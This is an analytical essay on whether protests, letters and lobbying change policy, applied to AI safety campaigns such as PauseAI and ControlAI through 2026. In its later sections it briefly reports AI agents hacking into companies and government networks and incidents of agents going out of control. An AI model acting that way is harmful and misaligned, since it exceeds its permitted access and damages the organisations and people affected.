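The result for unity matters to coalitions like the one that marched in London in February 2026. In the version with weak unity, some marchers wanted clearer asylum rules and others wanted peace in Syria, and the commentator said everybody seemed to have their own reason for coming. The London marchers had many reasons but one official demand, so they fell between the two versions. A politician who saw only their placards might well have judged them closer to the weak version.

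A later experiment ranked the features differently. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) gave 1,003 Belgian local politicians descriptions of protests that varied in size, peacefulness and how easily a politician could act on the demand. The politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests. Size mostly affected whether they would raise the issue within their party.

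### What rain revealed about the Tea Party

The effect of a real protest is harder to measure, because large crowds gather where many people already agree with them. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain as a natural experiment to avoid this problem. The Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. Rain roughly halved attendance, so the study compared dry counties with rainy ones, allowing for each county's past votes and usual chance of rain.

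In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was about one percentage point higher in dry counties than in rainy ones, or about 12 extra votes for each extra protester. Sitting members of Congress also voted more conservatively if their district had been dry. In 2010 the difference was about 3 to 4 points on a 100-point scale on which the average Democrat and the average Republican were about 85 points apart.

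The first Tea Party rallies seem to have worked mainly by introducing people who then organised together. Counties with dry weather for those rallies had about 13 per cent more local Tea Party organisers a year later, and their rallies in April 2010 were roughly twice as large. Madestam and colleagues doubt that lawmakers were just treating turnout as a measure of public opinion. Lawmakers doing that should have allowed for the weather, and the effect should have faded as better information arrived, but it didn't.

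All this assumes that rain affected politics only by keeping people away from the rallies. The statistician Andrew Gelman distrusts the method. He points out in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017) that rain falls on whole regions at once, so the study's 2,758 counties amount to perhaps five or ten independent cases. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) uses simulations to show that in such cases standard tests can find effects that don't exist, in the worst case 99 per cent of the time.

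Madestam and colleagues had partly answered this by repeating their analysis with rain on other days between 1980 and 2008. Rain on those days was just as regional, but none of them produced a combined effect as large as that of the actual protest day.

A harder objection to answer is that weather might affect the outcome by some other route. Sunshine might have made the rallies look better on television, for example. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 possible routes of this kind. Plausible effects of this sort are often large enough to overturn published results, according to a summary by PoliSciData, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The mechanism is more credible, because Gelman, who rejects the statistics, also thinks protests work mainly by getting potential activists more involved.

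PauseAI UK's largest march drew about 1,000 people. The average Tea Party rally drew 815, and the Tea Party held more than 500 rallies in a single day.

### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's estimates of how Black-led protests moved votes rest on two different assumptions. For nonviolent protest, *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared how the same counties voted in 1964, 1968 and 1972, depending on whether there had been a protest within 100 miles in the previous two years. This assumes that nothing else affecting votes changed at the same time in the counties near protests. His largest estimates for violent protest rely on rain, as the Tea Party study does, so Mellon's criticism applies to them too.

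Omar Wasow studied 137 violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, nearly all of them within a week. Rain during that week predicted how white counties voted in November, but rain in the days before the murder or later in the month did not. This makes it less likely that the result arose because rainy counties had different politics. Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75 per cent of 10,000 simulated elections without those protests.

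Wasow also studied how protest changed which political issues got attention. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent by the middle of 1963, after a wave of protests. Newspapers covering nonviolent protests wrote more about rights, even when the police attacked the marchers. When protesters used violence, newspapers wrote more about riots, and members of Congress talked more about them too.

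The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest and happened when racial tension was much greater. Wasow's results are a strong argument against violence, but because his nonviolent category includes sit-ins that broke the law, they can't show whether lawful marches work better than peaceful blockades. Experiments on radical flanks address that question more directly.

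### Does a movement need 3.5 per cent of the population?

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth's data on campaigns between 1900 and 2006, in which no campaign failed if its peak participation reached that level. That share of the population would be about 2.4 million people in Britain and about 12 million in the United States.

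Those campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying army or break away from a state. In research co-written by Maria Stephan and cited by Wasow, nonviolent campaigns of this kind succeeded about 53 per cent of the time and violent ones about 26 per cent. A ruler can fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, and they may be more willing to do so if their relatives are in the crowd. A pause on AI needs a majority in a legislature and, eventually, a treaty, neither of which requires anyone to disobey an order.

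Chenoweth has since described the figure as a rule of thumb and pointed to exceptions, including Bahrain, where a larger share of the population took part in a failed uprising that began in 2011. Most of the successful campaigns did not reach 3.5 per cent. The number is therefore neither a requirement nor a guarantee for a regulatory campaign, and PauseAI shouldn't treat it as a target.

### Emails and phone calls to legislators

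Field experiments on contacting legislators give clearer evidence than studies that rely on rainfall. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran one in New Hampshire during a campaign for a bill. Supporters emailed a random set of legislators. The essay *Writing Your Representatives* reports that these legislators received only about three messages each and were 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to vote for the bill.

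New Hampshire is unusual, however, because its lower house has 400 members, or about one for every 3,500 people. Relative to population, three emails to one of them are equivalent to about 650 to a member of the United States House of Representatives, who represents around 760,000 people.

Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to have a policy against bullying. A consulting firm rang constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator straight away. Each legislator chosen for calls was meant to get 22, 33 or 65, while the others got none from the experiment (Bergan, 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). Those chosen for calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than the others. Larger numbers of calls had no detectable additional effect.

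Both experiments assume that the contacted legislators and the rest were alike apart from the contact. Random selection makes this likely in a large group, but Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so chance could account for part of the gap. The experiments also assume that calls to one legislator didn't affect how others voted. If legislators who got calls told colleagues about them, the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

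Bergan warned that bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had no clear positions. He expected contacting lawmakers to matter less on a prominent or divisive issue. In 2023, AI may have been similar to bullying in these ways, but it is becoming less so.

If the first few calls to a lawmaker have most of the effect, a campaign gains more from supporters spread across many districts than from the same number in one. British MPs by convention deal only with their own constituents, so a hundred PauseAI volunteers in one London constituency have only one MP to write to. If each lived in a different constituency, they could reach a hundred MPs, almost a sixth of the House of Commons.

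Constituents may sway legislators more than policy expertise does. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found that offering legislators policy expertise had no effect. Three lobbyists are too few to represent the profession. Still, volunteers who can't explain how to verify a treaty may be more useful to a campaign than they think, because they can vote for or against their legislator.

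### Do mass letters still work?

In 2018, 23 per cent of Americans said they had contacted a politician in the past year, according to the economist Lucy Page. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* notes that sending ten thousand emails now costs campaign groups about as much as sending a hundred. Groups therefore send more, partly to keep their own supporters involved, and legislators' offices have had to find new ways to process the duplicates and form letters.

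Bergan's New Hampshire result shows that email can work, but it came from an earlier period and a handful of messages. In the study's conclusion, reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), he thought phone calls might work better. Legislators had told pollsters that they paid more attention to calls and personal visits, and campaigns to raise voter turnout had found face-to-face contact far more effective than email. His two experiments can't show whether calls work better than email, because they took place in different states and concerned different bills.

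The one-minute tools that PauseAI's organisers favour are probably most useful for finding people who will do something harder. A group that invited everyone who used these tools to visit their MP would combine mobilising with organising, as the most active chapters in Han's study did.

AI can now write a different letter for every supporter, which makes it harder for a lawmaker's office to recognise a mass campaign. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. The reply rates for the two groups of emails differed by less than two percentage points.

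That experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because few legislators in 2020 had reason to suspect that a machine had written to them, and GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models. Kreps and Kriner also measured replies, which staff often write, rather than votes. Researchers don't seem to have published a comparable test since AI-written mail became common, so any account of how legislators treat it now is largely guesswork.

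Experience with form letters suggests that offices will respond to AI-written letters by giving less weight to the text and more to things that are harder to fake, such as a home address in the district, a phone conversation or a meeting. If so, AI-written letters would also make honest ones less valuable. A volunteer who writes three clumsy sentences about her own job may do better than one who sends a polished page, provided the office believes she wrote them.

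### Why is it easier to change the agenda than the law?

In a 2010 review, Edwin Amenta and colleagues concluded that most studies showed the largest movements had been influential, but that researchers had not established how much they mattered. In an earlier review, Paul Burstein and April Linton found that political organisations of all kinds, including parties, affected policy no more than about half the time. Both reviews drew on published studies, which tend to cover prominent movements, so small groups probably have less influence on average.

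Influence on what politicians discuss is easier to find. *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, by Walgrave and Vliegenthart, followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000. Demonstrations affected legislation and how much attention parliament and government paid to an issue, though by different amounts. Part of the effect came through media coverage.

A politician can easily raise a subject alone, but passing a law requires many people to agree, and opponents can block it at each stage. Suppose a bill must get through five stages and has a 70 per cent chance at each, which gives it about a 17 per cent chance of passing. If a movement forces the subject onto the agenda, making the first stage certain, the bill's chance rises only to about 24 per cent.

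British climate policy in 2019 followed this pattern. After Extinction Rebellion's protests in London that spring, Parliament adopted the language of a "climate emergency", according to Waging Nonviolence, but the motion was not binding. Eight weeks later Britain set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, rather than by 2025 as Extinction Rebellion wanted. However, ministers had asked their official advisers to study such a target before the protests began.

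Organised business makes the later stages harder. Wouters and Walgrave, summarising other research, note that policy tends to favour the status quo and the preferences of richer people, and that it follows public opinion most closely on issues the public cares about. When few people pay attention, lawmakers are freer to please a lobby. Money also helps people get meetings. When a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, senior policymakers made themselves available considerably more often if they knew the members were campaign donors.

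No large industry stood to lose from Michigan's anti-bullying law, whereas AI companies would lose a great deal from a pause. Public attention probably makes each letter count for less, as Bergan suspected, but it also makes it harder for companies to settle the matter quietly. A group facing a rich opponent is therefore likely to gain more from public attention than it loses in influence per letter.

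### How Europe stopped most genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s, European campaigners held back genetically modified (GM) crops, a profitable technology that had not caused a disaster. Most Europeans had given little thought to these crops, which companies such as Monsanto had begun selling. In March 1996, at about the time GM crops arrived in Europe, Britain's "mad cow" crisis destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following February. Neither event concerned the safety of GM food, but both made people more suspicious of what scientists and companies were doing to animals and plants.

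Campaign groups used this suspicion well. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Most protests were small and designed for the cameras, and none of the best-known drew tens of thousands of people. Consumer groups, religious groups and farmers joined in. By the spring of 1999, campaigners had pushed the major British supermarkets into removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

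Several national governments, some of which included Green parties, had meanwhile banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five countries said they would block any new approvals, and the Union granted none for several years. It also tightened its labelling rules. Seed companies came to prefer common European rules to bans that varied by country. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

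This is a single case, and nobody can say how far the campaign would have got without mad cow disease. Some of the conditions that helped it also exist for AI, but not the most important ones.

| | GM crops in Europe | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming news | Mad cow disease, Dolly the sheep | AI agents hacking into companies, September 2026 |
| Benefit to the public | Slightly cheaper food at best | Many people use AI every day |
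| Buyers who could refuse it | A few supermarket chains | Millions of businesses and individuals |
| Governments that could block it | A handful of European states | Mainly the United States and China |
| Effect of a local ban | Keeps the crops out of local fields | Little protection from a system built elsewhere |

Waging Nonviolence wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet had a "trigger event", one that makes a movement grow suddenly. The hacking reports of September 2026 may have been one, since they came just before PauseAI UK's surge in sign-ups. They were also much more closely related to the movement's warnings than the cloning of Dolly the sheep was to GM soya.

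European governments could try to repeat the rest of the GM campaign by refusing to approve certain AI products. Companies that wanted to keep selling in Europe might then accept stricter common rules, as the seed companies did. That would help people who worry about surveillance or children's safety, but it would do much less for those who fear extinction. American AI companies could keep training larger models, just as American farmers kept planting GM crops throughout Europe's moratorium.

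## What have AI safety groups changed so far?

AI safety groups have won nothing on the scale of Europe's moratorium on GM crops, and no government appears to have adopted the pause that PauseAI wants. But lawmakers in several countries have met campaigners, signed their statements and introduced bills, and one company gave a government body early access to a model after campaigners complained. The groups can fairly claim credit for some of these results, though others would probably have happened without them.

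### When does a group deserve credit?

A group can reasonably claim credit for a change if it acted beforehand, a decision-maker or document confirms its part, and other explanations are weaker. Timing alone proves little, because campaigners ask for many things and some would happen anyway.

A group deserves most credit for changes that were unlikely to happen without it. Suppose a change has a 70 per cent chance of happening without a campaign and a 90 per cent chance with one. In 100 such cases with a campaign, the change happens 90 times. If campaigning never backfires, the campaign made the difference in 20 of those 90 cases, or 22 per cent. If the chances are instead 10 per cent without a campaign and 50 per cent with one, the campaign made the difference in 40 of 50 cases, or 80 per cent.

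Results also differ in how strongly they bind people. A debate or news report draws attention to a subject, and a meeting gives campaigners access to a lawmaker, but none of these obliges anyone to act. A company can break a promise, whereas a binding law is harder to escape, though also harder to win.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests. PauseAI UK thought this broke commitments the company had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The group's members emailed their MPs, and 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter of complaint (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, August 2025). One signatory, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, wrote in PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) that Google had to be open about who tested its systems.

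According to da Rui and Fournes, press coverage of the letter established that Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Persuading 60 lawmakers to sign was a real achievement for a volunteer group, and the timing is consistent with the letter having influenced Google's decision. But neither Google nor the institute seems to have said that it did, and Da Rui and Fournes note only the order of events. Google had already made safety commitments in Seoul and might have arranged the access anyway. The letter may well have made early access more likely, but it does not oblige Google to offer the same for its next model.

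### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI has the best-documented record of these groups, although its paid staff did most of the work. In December 2024 its advisers began asking British lawmakers for meetings, where they explained the risk of extinction and invited them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

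This assessment comes from people who disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI. Its figures for emails are more believable because they are less flattering. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Those made up 4 to 8 per cent of all signatures. Bergan's few emails in New Hampshire seem to have achieved far more, but they concerned an ordinary bill in a very small constituency.

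ControlAI's link to legislation is much clearer. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. ControlAI says it advised on the amendment. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. ControlAI therefore deserves a large share of the credit for putting a ban before Parliament.

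Getting the ban into law is much harder. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs rarely pass. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support this bill, but that the government said it was not the right approach. At least 93 members of the two Houses had already signed ControlAI's milder statement. The gap suggests that some of them accept the warning but not the ban, though others may have missed the letter.

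lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it gained supporters unusually quickly. The most successful at changing the law was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the House of Commons, signed a motion. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI's statement had roughly 47 MPs behind it in May 2026, about 7 per cent of the Commons. It has plenty of access to backbenchers but much less to ministers. Official records for the 15 months to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

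The groups' results also overlap, and adding up their lists of supporters would count some people twice. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, signed both PauseAI UK's letter and ControlAI's statement and co-sponsored the shutdown amendment. Lake, who had also signed the letter, secured a debate on regulating advanced AI, scheduled for 19 November 2026. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

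### Meetings in Berlin, Brussels and Ottawa

PauseAI Germany says it has briefed more than 40 of the Bundestag's 630 members. It also persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for the German government to support "red lines" for AI. These are useful contacts, but da Rui and Fournes, who report both figures, don't name a vote or policy that changed as a result.

PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 drew eight of the Parliament's 720 members. Da Rui and Fournes say it led one of them, Brando Benifei, to suggest restricting AI development beyond certain levels of capability. Benifei had helped steer the European Union's AI Act through Parliament, so he knew the subject well before he met PauseAI. His own account of what prompted the suggestion would be better evidence of the conference's influence.

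Another member, Saskia Bricmont, told the organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. Da Rui and Fournes treat this as evidence that briefings need a movement behind them. They may be right, but politicians can also cite a lack of public support as a polite way to refuse a request.

Similarly, *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) claims that the group's work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk. ControlAI's staff testified alongside other experts, so the group did have access, but the hearings might have happened without its work.

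### Three American victories

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI safety organisations had opposed the moratorium, but they were probably not the decisive part of a large coalition that also included Republican governors, children's advocates and attorneys general from both parties. Marsha Blackburn, the senator who moved to strike it out, spoke mostly about protecting children and artists. She represents Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

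The tally also overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Its supporters soon signalled that they would try again, according to the Brennan Center (2025).

California's SB 53 has a firmer link to a campaign group. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode helped to win it as one of the bill's official sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that promote a bill and often help to draft it. The law is milder than many safety campaigners had wanted in 2024, when Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener then based much of SB 53 on advice from experts Newsom had appointed, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

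New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. It also requires developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Neither law limits how capable a model can become. Legislators and professional policy groups did most of the visible work on both laws, and no sponsor appears to have credited PauseAI US or Stop AI.

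### How much did the events of 2026 matter?

The behaviour of AI systems gave lawmakers reasons to worry in 2026. Before the Commons debate, Lake cited AI systems that had hacked into companies and government networks, and a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) likewise attributes much of the American backlash to incidents in which AI agents went out of control. In October a new body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and began setting up a way to report incidents.

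The order of events helps to separate the effects of these causes from those of campaigning. ControlAI had more than 110 British lawmakers on its list by March 2026, and Sobel proposed his emergency powers that same month. The hacking reports came later, in the summer and autumn, so they can't have caused either, though they made it easier for Lake to argue for a debate.

Campaigning and alarming news can also reinforce each other. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement has to be ready before a crisis arrives, and Sobel's bill supports their argument to some extent. Sobel had already worked with ControlAI on AI law when public alarm rose, and the group had a text ready for him to introduce. If the crisis had come first, drafting a bill would have taken time.

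People outside the AI safety movement also pressed for regulation, for their own reasons. In September the UK Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI law, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children. Teachers' unions helped fund a campaign committee that opposed candidates close to the AI industry. A lawmaker who backs regulation in 2026 may have heard from all of these people without meeting a PauseAI volunteer.

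### Who won the midterms?

AI's supporters and critics also spend money on American elections, including through super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, while its opponents want stronger safeguards.

| Network | Largest known backers | Result in November 2026 |
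|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost the three competitive races it picked |
| Public First | Anthropic | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

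The pro-safety side outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses federal filings. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, nearly 70 times what PauseAI had spent in three years. This made an AI company the biggest known backer of the campaign to regulate AI companies, which is a reason to watch what kind of regulation the winners now support.

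Leading the Future looked much richer when it started. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its three main committees had reported raising only $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political money. The larger figure may include pledges and money given to Build American AI, the network's non-profit. The network received no donations between July and September, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff objected.

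By mid-October the network had spent about $28 million supporting or opposing candidates and had a little over $20 million left. The other $27 million or so of the $75.8 million went to everything else. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that more than $30 million went through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

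The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's authors, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores thought the spending had at least drawn attention to AI.

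All ten candidates targeted by the two newer pro-safety committees lost in November. The committees' lists add up to eleven because both included Jon Husted of Ohio. But nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than AI. It supported candidates from both parties for the same reason, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost.

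Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favourable to AI. This means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats. If nearly all of them had equally favourable records, AI may not have caused any of the losses.

### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres won much more clearly on the same day. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and that 40 of the results went against development. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. In several Ohio towns, the partial bans apply to sites that use more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters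 rejected a requirement to review certain developments.

AI safety groups can claim little credit for voters rejecting data centre projects in nearly 40 towns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces the anger to electricity bills and pollution, and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years. Residents also worried about water, noise and land use.

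The campaign against data centres had several advantages that a pause campaign lacks. A town council or a local ballot can stop a particular data centre, but no single council or electorate can stop AI development. The people who would live beside a data centre can easily find one another, and they expect to be worse off within a few years if it is built. Someone who votes for a ban in Piqua, Ohio, can see whether it worked, whereas the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is invisible.

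Developers can also get round these victories easily. One who can't build in Piqua can look for a site elsewhere, so even dozens of local bans might only move AI development or make it more expensive. Some of the measures were advisory and don't stop anything by themselves.

### Do voters care enough?

Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want more careful development, according to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), which cites polling reported by the Associated Press. But Wiblin, who works for a careers organisation concerned about AI risk, adds that most people don't yet rank it among their most important issues.

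American polls from November seem to conflict on how much AI influenced votes. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1 per cent said AI had been the main reason for their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both results can be right, because a voter can call AI a major factor alongside prices, health care and corruption, but can choose only one main reason. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so its 56 per cent includes people who care about their electricity bill and have never thought about extinction. Cygnal's question is more relevant to a campaigner who wants politicians to fear losing votes over a pause, though it probably understates how much a secondary concern can matter in a close race.

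Polls about data centres are easier to interpret. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they would oppose an AI data centre in their own community. In October, 71 per cent of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on building new ones (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A pause on something specific can therefore be popular, but people who support this ban may not have decided whether companies should stop training larger models in existing data centres.

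### What is law in December 2026?

| Place | Law | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53: safety plans and incident reports | |
| New York | RAISE Act: similar duties | |
| United States, federal | No ban or pause | AI Kill Switch Act; a ban on superintelligence planned by Senator Bernie Sanders |
| Britain | No ban or pause | Sobel's ban on superintelligence; emergency shutdown powers |
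| European Union | AI Act: safety duties for makers of the most capable models | Benifei's idea of limits beyond certain capabilities |

Supporters of a ban may gain an ally in the next US Senate. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, and his Republican opponent lost in November. Pinsent Masons thought Sanders's bill was unlikely to progress while Republicans controlled Congress and the Trump administration wanted faster AI development.

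Burnham has said Britain is "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI. Lake and ControlAI want him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement. His government could do that without supporting Sobel's bill.

Even Sobel's bill falls short of PauseAI's demand. The bill would criminalise developing superintelligence in Britain, restrict work that leads towards it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. PauseAI wants an international pause that also covers systems well below superintelligence. The British ban would directly affect Google DeepMind's work in London, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's work in the United States.
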